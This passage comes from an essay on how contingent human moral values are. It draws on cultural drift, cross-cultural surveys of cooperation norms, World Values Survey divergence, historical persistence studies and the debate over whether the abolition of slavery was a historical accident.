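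A whole nation can also learn the same lesson from a single event. Boyd and colleagues suggest that losing the Second World War moved Japan from a militaristic morality to a more pacifist one. They add that Japan could easily have won the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway, and that if the United States had then sought peace, the Japanese might have learned that militarism works. Such shocks change values as quickly in large populations as in small ones. Within a few years, they can replace values that came from one historical accident with values that came from another.

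### Has selection between cultures become too weak?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that values are now drifting because cultures rarely die. He uses "drift" more broadly than the models do, for any cultural change that adaptive pressure doesn't guide. He says that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, which war, famine and disease often tested. If one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it.

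Hanson thinks every part of this process has since got worse. Peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single elite world culture, so selection has less variety. Wealth and peace let failing cultures survive. The environment changes much faster, with the world economy doubling in less than 20 years. The people we most admire are often activists who push for cultural change. Technology and business still improve because one firm can try a new method without waiting for everybody else, but norms that people have to share are much harder to test this way. Hanson points to falling fertility as the clearest sign of trouble.

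If Hanson is right about the loss of variety, it should make values more contingent, because an accident in a single world culture affects everyone. When there were many separate cultures, an accident in one affected few people, and different accidents partly cancelled out, as they did for Ember Sky across eight worlds.

Hanson says weaker selection could let values wander at random, but could also let people return to a human nature that earlier cultures had moved them away from. He thinks rich societies may be going back to the ways of foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work and religion. If so, values would be converging on a shared prior, and reruns of history that became rich and peaceful would grow more alike, even if their farming ancestors had held very different values.

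Assadi gives reasons to think the present weakness of selection may be temporary. If people can get only so much wealth from a fixed stock of resources, population growth could eventually push incomes back towards subsistence, and societies would have less to spare for costly values. Technology now changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to outcompete the others before conditions change again, but this would end if technological progress slowed. Hanson himself expects differences in fertility to have a large effect within a few centuries. Groups such as the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling every 20 years, and at that rate a group would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years. He thinks their descendants would in turn become rich and start to drift.

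Hanson argues that drift of this kind is bad because lineages with maladaptive values disappear, and so can't achieve anything else they care about. That is a good reason to want values compatible with survival. But it doesn't show that the values best at surviving are the ones worth having, and the early farmers give us reason to doubt that they are.

All of these processes depend on new people replacing old ones, and AI might change that. Assadi points out that AI systems needn't age or die, and that people could copy them exactly and reset any goals that drifted. If such systems passed one generation's values on to every later one, they would be close to the perfect learners in Griffiths and Kalish's chain, and would preserve all of that generation's values, including the accidental ones. Hanson doubts that immortality is enough to keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he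 observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values, and that software changes too. He thinks values would converge sooner if central authorities had the power to limit competition between them.

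## Do separate societies arrive at the same values?

Societies that have developed for long periods with little contact are something like reruns of human history. When Columbus crossed the Atlantic, the peoples of the Americas had been almost completely isolated from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Any value that people on both sides of the ocean shared had either survived from their common ancestors or developed separately on each side.

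These natural reruns are less controlled than Music Lab's worlds, because the societies had different climates, crops and diseases. Agreement among them is therefore more impressive, since a value that appears in both the Arctic and the Amazon can't depend much on its surroundings. But disagreement is harder to interpret, since two societies may differ by accident or because different rules suit deserts and rice fields.

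### Galton's problem

A more serious difficulty is that few societies have really been separate. If 30 societies forbid the same thing, each may have come up with the rule independently, or 29 may have borrowed or inherited it from the other one. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the scientist Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much evidence is lost. If n societies fall into groups of m related ones, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, they are worth only as much as

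n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent societies. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 60 societies in six groups of ten are worth about 11.

Having fewer independent societies matters even when they all agree. Suppose all 60 societies approve of returning favours. If they are independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of societies formed in the same way would not approve. If they provide only as much evidence as 11 independent societies, that limit rises to 24%.

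### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for values that recur everywhere. They theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation that people face wherever they live together. They used game theory to derive seven behaviours that they predicted every society would consider good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property.

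Property shows how the reasoning works. Suppose two equally strong people want a fruit tree worth 4 units, and losing a fight over it costs 10. If they fight, each can expect (4 − 10)/2, or −3 units. If whoever found the tree first keeps it, one gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so both avoid an expected loss. People in any rerun of history would have had things to fight over, and so a reason to adopt some rule of this kind. (A rule that the latecomer takes the tree would also prevent the fight, but then the tree would change hands every time somebody new turned up.)

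To test the theory, the researchers searched an archive of anthropologists' reports for passages about ethics and norms in 60 societies from around the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had spent over a year in the society and knew its language. Coders read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

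Of the 962 such judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed dominance, though seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk approving of respect for property. The seven values also appeared about equally often in every region of the world. Respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies, helping family in 78%, and bravery in 53%.

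This is strong evidence that few societies, if any, simply reverse these values. But the method made counterexamples hard to find. The instructions let coders treat the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. Under the theory, people can also condemn a cooperative act when it interferes with a larger form of cooperation, and Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk case similarly, as one value overriding another. The evidence for dividing disputed resources is especially thin, with only 17 paragraphs about nine societies. Even if those nine were fully independent, up to 28% of societies might not share the value.

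The researchers used a sample designed to reduce Galton's problem, but they accept that the sample doesn't remove it. The reports' average publication date was 1961, and by then missionaries, traders and colonial officials had reached most of the world. Some of the agreement may therefore be recent.

Some of this agreement may also be very old. If people already valued bravery and family loyalty before they spread out of Africa, a single accident before then could explain why these values are shared across all 60 societies. They would reappear if history were rerun from any point after the migration, but might not if it were rerun from an earlier one. The theory gives a reason to expect them in earlier reruns too, since any people who lived in groups would have faced the same problems. But a survey of societies that all share ancestors can't test that.

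*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Each value had its own list of words, such as "gallant" for heroism and "ownership" for property. Most of the values again appeared in most societies, with only small differences between regions or between farmers, herders and hunter-gatherers.

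The larger sample adds less than its size suggests, because the word counts are inaccurate. In paragraphs that people had already coded by hand, the word-counting program flagged 579 as about family values, but 469 of those were not. It found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while human coders had found it in 15%. It also can't distinguish praise from blame, so a paragraph that condemned helping one's family would get the same score as one that recommended it.

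The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more informative. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa place no value on fighting and that their heroes are healers. Among the Pashtun, adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and took success as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues think such cases reflect competition between the seven values. That is plausible for daring theft, which people admire as a kind of bravery, but the !Kung San seem instead to give bravery in battle almost no weight.

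Cooperation also covers only part of morality. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, neither of which seems to be mainly about cooperation. He considers much of sexual morality a biological accident, a side effect of disgust that evolved for other purposes. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* similarly questions whether theories of universal morality cover everything that concerned traditional societies. The values least connected with cooperation may well vary most between reruns, but neither survey of the archive examined them.

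### The same values in a different order

Two societies can agree on all seven values and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a man learns that his brother has robbed a neighbour. Both societies approve of family loyalty and respect for property, but one expects him to protect his brother and the other expects him to report the theft. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 orders, and many of those orders would lead to different verdicts in some case.

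The archive studies found that societies share the values, but did not measure how they rank them. From reading the paragraphs, Curry and colleagues had the impression that rankings vary. Some societies seemed to put family before the group, and others the group before family. Some imposed an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others put the group's peace above revenge. Even a single society may have no settled ranking. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of feuds in Montenegro, where the rest of the tribe badly wanted peace but also deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge.

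There is some evidence of agreement on rankings too. The supplement to the study by Curry and colleagues lists earlier research in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how serious different offences were relative to each other, and on how much punishment was appropriate. But agreeing that robbery is worse than begging is probably easier than agreeing on whether a robber's brother should turn him in.

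Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, studied conflicts between values by collecting 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The same general pattern of preferences appeared in every country, but its strength varied substantially. If that is typical, rerunning history would produce societies that agree on which considerations matter and whether each counts for or against an act, but not on how much weight each should get.

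For an AI trained on moral judgments, as Delphi was, how people weigh values against each other matters as much as which values they hold. Most of the hard cases in its training data are hard because two things that nearly everyone values conflict.

### Forty years of surveys

Ethnographers' reports can show that a value exists in a society, but they don't reliably show how many people hold it. Most researchers measure that with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in over 100 countries about religion, family, politics and sex since 1981.

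The survey's founders wanted to know whether countries become alike as they get richer. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic security leads people to care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression. By 2000, the survey had covered 65 societies with three quarters of the world's population. People in richer societies were more tolerant and trusting, and less attached to absolute rules. But countries with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still differed in ways that wealth could not explain. Members of different religions within one country differed much less than the countries did, so this history seems to shape people's values through national life as well as through their own faith.

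Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used all seven waves of the survey to test whether countries' values are becoming more alike. They analyzed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to the 40 questions about values asked in every wave. For each question, they put every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how spread out they are. If two countries stayed at 0.2 and 0.3 while two others rose from 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.9, the standard deviation would rise from about 0.11 to 0.27.

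The spread between countries increased for 27 of the 40 values. It grew most on questions about individual freedom, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable (up 141%) and whether children should learn obedience (up 42%). Rich Western countries account for most of the change. Between the first and most recent surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

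Several other analyses seem to contradict this. Jackson and Medvedev cite one that found individualism rising around the world, and another in which 18 countries moved towards the values of rich Western ones between the 1990s and the 2010s. But countries can all move in the same direction while the gaps between them grow. Between 2000 and 2020, for example, income per person doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

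Growing gaps may also be temporary. Suppose two countries follow the same path from rejecting a value to accepting it, but one is 30 years behind. At the start, support might be 5% in the first country and close to zero in the second. After 45 years it could be 82% and 18%, and after 90 years over 99% and 95%. A survey that covered only the first 45 years would show the countries diverging, even though they would later converge. Jackson and Medvedev found that divergence has slowed, and that in 33 countries surveyed in each of three decades, it did not increase significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. We would expect this if the slower countries were starting to catch up, but it could also happen because the faster ones had little room left to change.

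However, a delay can't explain why Pakistanis moved away from the Australian view of obedience. Countries have also become more like their neighbours even as regions moved apart. The association between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled over the period, from 0.16 to 0.35 on a standardised scale, although the first figure comes from only 11 countries. European Union members have likewise grown more similar to each other and less similar to Central Asian countries. If countries keep converging within regions, the world may end up with a few moral cultures, each shared by many countries.

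Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries whose citizens agree with each other tend to differ more from the rest of the world, while the average answers of divided countries such as India and South Africa look more typical. A country's average can resemble other countries' averages because its people hold opposing views that cancel out, and an AI that learned only the averages would treat that as agreement.

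### Why did liberal values spread?

Liberal values have clearly gained ground over a longer period than the survey covers. Most governments that aren't democratic now pretend to be, which would have been strange 200 years ago. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what makes the future good, gives three explanations for this trend, each of which implies a different outcome if history were rerun.

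One view is that liberal values swept the world in a single wave, and that different values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian. On this view, if history were rerun many times from 1700, different values would often become dominant, depending on who won.

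Another explanation is that industrial life favours liberal values, perhaps because societies that hold them do better economically. If so, a rerun of history in which China industrialised first should still end up fairly liberal, though perhaps at a different date and with different slogans. Only reruns in which nobody industrialised would lack liberal values. Forethought adds that the trend towards liberal values might end once AI makes human labour economically worthless, because the conditions behind it would be gone.

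The remaining explanation is pressure to conform. Countries that share their trading partners' values find it easier to trade and have less reason to fear war, and powerful countries sometimes press others to adopt theirs. Under pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Britain similarly pressed other countries to give up slavery. If such pressure explains the spread of liberal values, the countries in each rerun of history would converge, but on whatever values the most powerful ones happened to hold.

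Pressure to conform may be how a wave of values that depended on historical accident spread, so the two explanations are compatible. Both predict that values would differ greatly if history were rerun. Only the explanation based on industrial conditions predicts similar values each time, so the important question is how much of the spread it explains.

The surveys partly support it. In every wave, wealth was the strongest predictor of which countries had similar values, and Japan's answers are close to those of Germany and New Zealand despite its very different past. But within Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values, while Jackson and Medvedev found no significant association of this kind in Asia or Africa. They conclude that wealth may encourage liberal values in some regions and not in others, which would make its effect depend on history. Pressure to conform doesn't explain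 the survey results especially well either, because countries moved apart on divorce and homosexuality during four decades of growing trade. Such pressure may affect governments' public statements more than people's survey answers.

Galton's problem is at its worst for industrial societies. Industrialisation began in Britain, and every later industrial society could learn from Britain or its imitators, or was conquered by them. We have never observed a society that industrialised without knowing about Western values, so the similarity between Japanese and German values could come from industrialisation, from American occupation, or from both.

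Evidence from pre-industrial societies avoids some of this difficulty. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 of them. Groups that used money and traded with other communities had more stories about trust and about universalist morality, the view that the same moral rules apply to strangers as to one's own people. Enke compared neighbouring societies to see whether markets cause such values, and describes the result as tentative. If markets do cause them, at least one part of liberal morality should appear in most reruns of history where people trade widely. But trading with strangers gives people less reason to change their minds about divorce or whether children should be obedient.

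### What the plough left behind

If present conditions determined values, people living under the same conditions today would hold the same values, whatever happened to their ancestors. Economists have tested this by looking for the effects of events that ended long ago on people's values.

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) studied the effects of the plough. In the survey it used, the share of people who agreed that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt. The economist Ester Boserup had suggested in 1970 that such differences go back to farming methods. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, especially when animals pull the plough. Women can use a hoe much more easily than a plough. Where people ploughed, men therefore worked the fields and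 women worked at home, and in time people came to believe that women belonged there.

Alesina and colleagues combined ethnographic records of traditional farming with modern surveys. Descendants of plough users had less equal views about women and work, and fewer women among them had jobs, owned firms or held political office. The pattern held between countries, between districts within a country, and between ethnic groups within a district.

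Perhaps societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. To check, the researchers predicted plough use from how well the land suited two groups of cereals. Ploughs help more with wheat, barley and rye, which need a lot of land prepared quickly, than with sorghum and millet, which can be grown on thin or sloping soil where ploughing is difficult. People's beliefs about women could not have affected which cereals the land suited, and the predicted plough use was still associated with unequal views.

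The plough's influence might have lasted through laws and job markets rather than beliefs. To test this, the researchers also compared children of immigrants who had grown up in the same country, in Europe or the United States. Those whose ancestors had used the plough held less egalitarian views than others who had lived under the same laws.

An obvious objection is that Europeans used ploughs for many centuries and now have fairly equal gender roles. Alesina and colleagues reply that Western countries are less exceptional than they look. In 2000, the United States ranked 50th of 156 countries for women's share of national political positions and 47th of 181 for women's participation in the workforce. The reply is fair, but both ranks are well above the middle, so a plough-using past doesn't prevent later change. Alesina and colleagues also warn against concluding that only history matters.

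Alesina and colleagues chose soil and climate because these affect plough use and don't depend on human decisions. For the same reason, soil and climate would be much the same if history were rerun, and Egypt would still be good wheat country. In Beatty's terms, the study supports causal dependence, because people's views depend on what their ancestors did. It gives no evidence of unpredictability, since the same ancestors on the same land might well have adopted the plough every time.

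### What the slave trades left behind

The slave trades are a better example of a shock that might not have happened. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, combined a 2005 survey of Africans with historical records of how many people slave traders had taken from each ethnic group. Almost a century after the trades ended, people from the most heavily raided groups trusted their relatives, neighbours and local government less.

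How people became slaves helps explain the mistrust of relatives. In the 1840s, the missionary Sigismund Koelle interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone. About 40% had been kidnapped and just under a quarter captured in war, but almost a fifth had been sold by relatives or friends. Trusting people easily was dangerous where this happened, so parents had good reason to teach their children to be suspicious.

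Slave traders might have found more victims among groups that were already less trusting. Nunn and Wantchekon first controlled for known differences between groups, such as earlier prosperity and experience of colonial rule, and the estimated effect of the slave trades hardly changed. They then calculated how much influence unknown differences would need, compared with the known ones, to account for the rest of the effect. If controlling for known differences reduces an estimate by a tenth, for example, unknown ones would need nine times as much influence to remove the rest. For the slave trades, they would need between three and 11 times as much.

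The researchers also used distance from the coast. Groups near the sea lost more people to the traders, and their descendants are less trusting. If living by the sea made people suspicious for some other reason, the same pattern should appear elsewhere, but they found no significant relationship between trust and distance from the coast in Europe or Asia.

People in raided areas might be right not to trust their neighbours if the slave trade destroyed the courts and customs that kept people honest. Nunn and Wantchekon separated this from inherited mistrust by studying people who no longer lived where their ancestors had. Trust depended on both the history of a person's ethnic group and the history of the place where they now lived. The group's history had at least twice as much influence, so people had apparently carried the mistrust with them.

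How long such an effect will last depends on why it has lasted so far. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that raided societies may be stuck in a stable state in which mistrust produces weak institutions, which then justify the mistrust. This would be a kind of lock-in. Or the effect may be fading slowly. East Germans still held different views about the role of government after reunification, and economists estimated that this difference, created by 45 years of division, would take another 20 to 40 years to disappear. By the same proportion, the effects of a 400-year slave trade would take roughly 180 to 360 years to fade. That is only a rough guess from one very different case, but it makes it unsurprising that a trace remains after a century.

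We can be much less sure that history had to include the Atlantic slave trade than that Egypt had to grow wheat. Europeans might have reached the Americas later, or found another source of labour there. In either case, many people in West Africa would presumably trust their neighbours more than they do now.

Medieval marriage rules may have had an even wider effect. The Western Church forbade people to marry even distant cousins, which would have made it harder for families to form tight clans and may have pushed people to rely on strangers and on themselves. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that the Church's marriage and family policies, along with the Reformation and the French Revolution, might explain why wealth has made Western countries, but not others, more individualistic. They don't test this explanation. If it is correct, the individualism that looks like a natural result of getting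 rich depends partly on decisions that medieval bishops made without intending that result.

### Neighbouring places look alike

The economist Morgan Kelly argues that this kind of research exaggerates statistical significance. Neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything, from rainfall to religion, so any two things that vary smoothly across a map are quite likely to correlate by chance. The usual tests miss this because they treat every place as independent evidence. This is another form of Galton's problem, caused by proximity instead of borrowing.

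Suppose a study of 60 places finds an effect four times its standard error, which chance would produce about once in 16,000 tries. If the 60 places provide only as much information as 11 independent ones, then by the earlier formula the true standard error is about 2.3 times larger. The effect is then only 1.7 times its standard error, and chance would produce an effect that large about once in 11 tries.

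The two persistence studies have some protection against this problem. Alesina and colleagues compared ethnic groups within a single district, which removes the similarities that come from living in the same place. In the other study, distance from the sea had no clear connection with trust in Europe or Asia. This also helps, because an accidental geographic pattern would be no more likely to appear in Africa than elsewhere. But those are only two comparisons, and a chance pattern could still have appeared in Africa alone. Jackson and Medvedev's result on divergence is less exposed, since it concerns change over time and held when they allowed for the similarity of nearby countries.

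The comparison of immigrants' children is also not conclusive. It rules out the influence of the laws and markets where they grew up, but their ancestors' societies were not independent of each other. People whose families came from Turkey, Syria and Iraq share a great deal of religious and political history as well as a heritage of ploughing. The study controls for many such differences, but if some other part of that shared past produced their families' views on women and work, the children would have inherited them too, and the views would look like an effect of the plough.

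## Was the abolition of slavery an accident?

No country now permits slavery by law, and hardly anyone defends it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this agreement might never have come about. Abolition is his main historical example in arguing that moral values are contingent, and he deliberately chose a hard case. Few people would be surprised that vegetarianism is common in India because of religious tradition. But the condemnation of slavery feels obvious to nearly everyone, so if even that depended on accident, many other modern convictions could have too.

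MacAskill got the idea from the historian Anton Howes. Howes thought that without the campaign that began among American Quakers, abolition would have taken decades or centuries longer, or might not have happened at all. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this sounded wild at first, but after looking into it he considered it at least a "non-crazy claim".

Howes's claim covers three possibilities that people often confuse. The date may have been an accident, so that abolition could have come a century later. The route may have been an accident, so that a war or revolution could have ended slavery instead of a British campaign. Or abolition itself may have been an accident, so that slavery would still be legal today in many reruns of history. Only the third possibility makes abolition highly contingent by the measure MacAskill helped to devise, because a century's delay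 matters little if the ban then lasts for thousands of years.

### Why was there no earlier movement?

MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who asks in *Moral Capital* (2006) why a British movement against the slave trade began in the late 1780s and not earlier. As Brown told 80,000 Hours, people kept slaves in classical Greece and Rome, across the Islamic world, and in Korea and China. Many of them could see that slavery was morally doubtful. A long tradition in Roman and medieval law held that it was against nature, and Aristotle would hardly have needed to argue that some people are slaves by nature if nobody had questioned slavery.

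Earlier objections, however, were to the enslavement of particular groups. In the 16th century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans. In West Africa, Islamic reformers tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians. Brown knows of no organised movement before the 18th century that aimed to abolish slavery everywhere. Even people who had been enslaved did not always turn against slavery. Brown describes a group of West African princes who traded slaves, were captured and shipped to the Americas, and went back to trading slaves after they got home.

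Brown concludes that many people recognized that slavery was wrong, but few acted on it. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he often does even though he considers it ethically indefensible.

The Quakers were the first community to question slaveholding consistently. They had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, and slavery conflicted with their pacifism and their ideal of a simple life. Where they lived also mattered. In Pennsylvania and the colonies around it, slaves usually made up 5% or 10% of the population, so Quakers there saw slavery but could imagine their society without it. Barbados had many Quakers too, but its economy depended on slaves, and the few Quakers who objected were soon shut down.

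By the 1770s, American Quakers had decided that nobody who owned slaves could remain a member, but this rule applied only to Quakers. When the Americans urged wealthy English Quakers to lobby Parliament against the slave trade, the English at first refused.

In Brown's account, the American Revolution turned this private scruple into a public issue. Colonists who objected to British taxes appealed to natural rights, because an appeal to British rights only led back to the authority of Parliament. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker campaigner, asked why slaves didn't have natural rights as well. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Hardly anyone in this quarrel wanted to free the slaves, but each side was now blaming the other for something people had long treated as the way the world worked. This made supporting slavery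 shameful, so opposing it could be a sign of virtue.

Britain's defeat led some of its elite to ask what was wrong with the empire. In 1787, campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade, and Thomas Clarkson made the cause his life's work. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown doubts that British politicians would have made slavery an issue if the empire had stayed together. American colonists had been furious about the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, and would presumably have reacted far worse to rules about their slaves.

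### The moment or the activists?

Brown and MacAskill differ slightly on what was accidental about abolition. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, a largely sympathetic essay, the historian of slavery Wyman-McCarthy observes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. Brown and MacAskill agree that abolitionism needed both the moment and the activists.

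If the antislavery movement depended on a rare moment, rerunning history from 1787 would nearly always produce one, while rerunning it from 1750 would do so much less often. If it depended on a handful of unusual people, even reruns from 1787 might or might not produce one. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

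The abolitionists also had good luck after their movement began. The government that ended the slave trade in 1807 had come to power in 1806 for unrelated reasons and lasted only about a year. The Parliament that abolished slavery itself in 1833 was the product of an 1832 electoral reform with other aims. But abolitionists lobbied almost continuously for 50 years, and a group that persistent was likely to find a sympathetic government eventually. Brown accepts this, and thinks the unlikely event was the start of the movement, after which success became far more likely. The political luck is therefore good evidence that the date of abolition depended on chance, but weak evidence that abolition itself did.

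Wyman-McCarthy also notes that MacAskill focuses more on why the movement arose than on how it succeeded, and that recent historians tend to describe several overlapping movements, not one, with both Black and white activists. If several groups had their own reasons to oppose slavery, losing any one of them might have mattered less than the story of a few Quakers suggests.

### Was slavery dying anyway?

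The best-known argument that abolition was no accident comes from the historian Eric Williams. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's early industry, which then outgrew the sugar colonies. As these became less profitable, manufacturers came to see the colonies' protected markets as an obstacle. On this view, moral outrage mostly disguised economic motives.

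Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that abolition had damaged a thriving business. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) gives some of the figures. British ships carried more than half of the people taken across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and in 1805 British colonies in the West Indies produced more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 5% of Britain's GDP. By one estimate, the whole antislavery effort, including naval patrols and higher sugar prices, cost nearly 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

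These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain was getting rid of an unprofitable institution. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. But Drescher's reply doesn't refute everything Williams said. Wyman-McCarthy explains that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim about falling profits, while his claim that free-market ideas turned people against the slave system has held up better. Figueroa and Fouka point out that Williams was mainly concerned with the colonies' share of a growing economy. Sugar could remain profitable while the people who depended on it lost influence.

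Mechanisation alone probably wouldn't have ended slavery by now. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century, because owners wanted slaves for much more than field work, including as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex. Industrial states have also returned to forced labour on a huge scale, as Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union did.

### Factory towns and petitions

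Industrialisation could also have undermined slavery by giving power to people who had no stake in it. Figueroa and Fouka tested this with about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Parishes sent more petitions as they industrialised. To check that industry was the cause, Figueroa and Fouka used coal deposits and the locations of 15th-century water mills to predict where it would grow, and the link remained. On one surviving petition, from Manchester in 1806, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and tended to sign earliest.

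Members of Parliament followed a similar pattern in the 1833 debates on abolition. Those with industrial interests were more likely to oppose slavery, and only one of them had links to plantations, compared with 30% of MPs who were merchants. Money doesn't explain all of this, because MPs with noble titles were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than merchants, though only 7% of them had such links. Industrialists also appealed more often to fairness and avoiding harm, even in speeches on other subjects, so their values seem to have differed as well as their incomes.

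If industry regularly creates a class like this, abolition should follow in many reruns of history, though perhaps under different leaders. Brown rejects the general idea that wealth turns people against slavery, since the richest European nations of the 18th century were deeply committed to it. He finds a narrower version more plausible, in which opposition comes from people rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves. He also thinks historians should re-examine how industrialisation and abolition were connected.

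However, the petitions only record which places joined an existing campaign, and nine of the 12 founders of the 1787 society were Quakers. We can't tell from the petitions whether Manchester would have started its own campaign. The manufacturers' values may also have been accidental, because many early industrialists belonged to dissenting Protestant churches. In a country that industrialised under a different religion, factory owners might have seen nothing wrong with slavery.

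Brown thinks an antislavery movement might have arisen even without the Quakers, because Methodists and other evangelicals wanted to preach to slaves and grew frustrated with planters who prevented it. He also thinks Massachusetts might well have outlawed slavery on its own if the Revolution had not happened. He now gives more weight than he did in *Moral Capital* to intellectual changes in the 18th century, when writers ridiculed the old legal argument that slavery was a merciful alternative to killing prisoners of war. Any of these routes to abolition could have failed, but abolition would have failed only if they all did.

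### What the enslaved did

Schliesser (2022), in the Crooked Timber blog post *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill's account of abolition leaves out most of the violence and politics. MacAskill singles out Benjamin Lay, an eccentric early Quaker campaigner, but doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. Schliesser argues that MacAskill credits moral persuasion for what revolution, war and payments to slave owners also helped achieve.

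MacAskill's defence is that he was looking for the parts of the history that are hard to explain. Slaves had resisted throughout history, for obvious reasons, but a campaign by people who benefited from slavery was new. This is a sensible way to find out what was special about Britain, but a poor way to judge whether slavery would have ended without the British campaign. Causes that need no special explanation are the most likely to be present in every rerun of history, and slaves' wish to be free is surely one of them.

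Resistance by enslaved people had its largest success in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where a revolt that began in 1791 overthrew slavery in what was then the richest slave colony in the Americas. Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or power. Haiti looks like an exception, since its people freed themselves before Britain banned even the slave trade, but Brown attributes their victory to the particular circumstances of that revolutionary period. Elsewhere, slaveholding societies were organised to prevent revolts, with mutilation as a common punishment. Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802.

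Revolts may also have contributed to abolition indirectly, by influencing how British MPs voted. Leon-Ablan's unfinished draft, *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (2024), compares 192 British constituencies. MPs were more likely to support abolition when more residents of their constituency owned slaves in colonies that had revolts, and Leon-Ablan estimates that this accounts for 37 to 43 votes. Leon-Ablan suggests that revolts destroyed property and made colonies expensive to police, which lowered the value of slaves and made compensation more attractive to their owners. The price of slaves in Jamaica did fall after a large revolt.

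The exact number of votes may change in a finished version. But even if it holds, the effect depended on someone offering compensation. Compensation was on offer in the 1820s and 1830s because abolitionists had put emancipation before Parliament. Without them, a revolt might have lowered the price of slaves and led only to more soldiers.

Schliesser also thinks MacAskill exaggerates how universal slavery was. Many cultures did without it, and some early Stoics arguably opposed it. Living without slavery is different from abolishing a profitable slave system, but if many societies never adopted slavery, some reruns of history might have had much less of it to abolish.

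### How much can one abolition show?

MacAskill admits that he is judging the alternatives from "one data point". In its introduction to the interview with Brown, 80,000 Hours suggests that having only one is a clue that abolition was not inevitable, because if it had been, we should see several independent abolition movements in history.

Large slave societies existed for thousands of years without producing a lasting movement against slavery. This is a good argument that abolition wasn't inevitable within any few centuries of ancient or medieval history. Slavery did sometimes end without a movement. Serfdom had replaced it in England and France by about 1200, but both countries later enslaved people overseas. Chinese rulers tried several times to reform or abolish slavery, but it kept returning under new dynasties.

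The argument is much weaker for the period after 1780, because the first movement to succeed would have prevented others from arising independently. Suppose each of five countries then had a 1% chance per year of starting its own movement. The first would begin after about 20 years on average, and the chance that none would begin within a century is less than 1%. But if news of the first movement reached the other four countries within ten years, there is only about a one-in-three chance that any of them would have started its own before hearing of it. In the other two thirds of reruns of history, historians would find a single original movement and might conclude that it was a fluke, even though some movement was almost certain.

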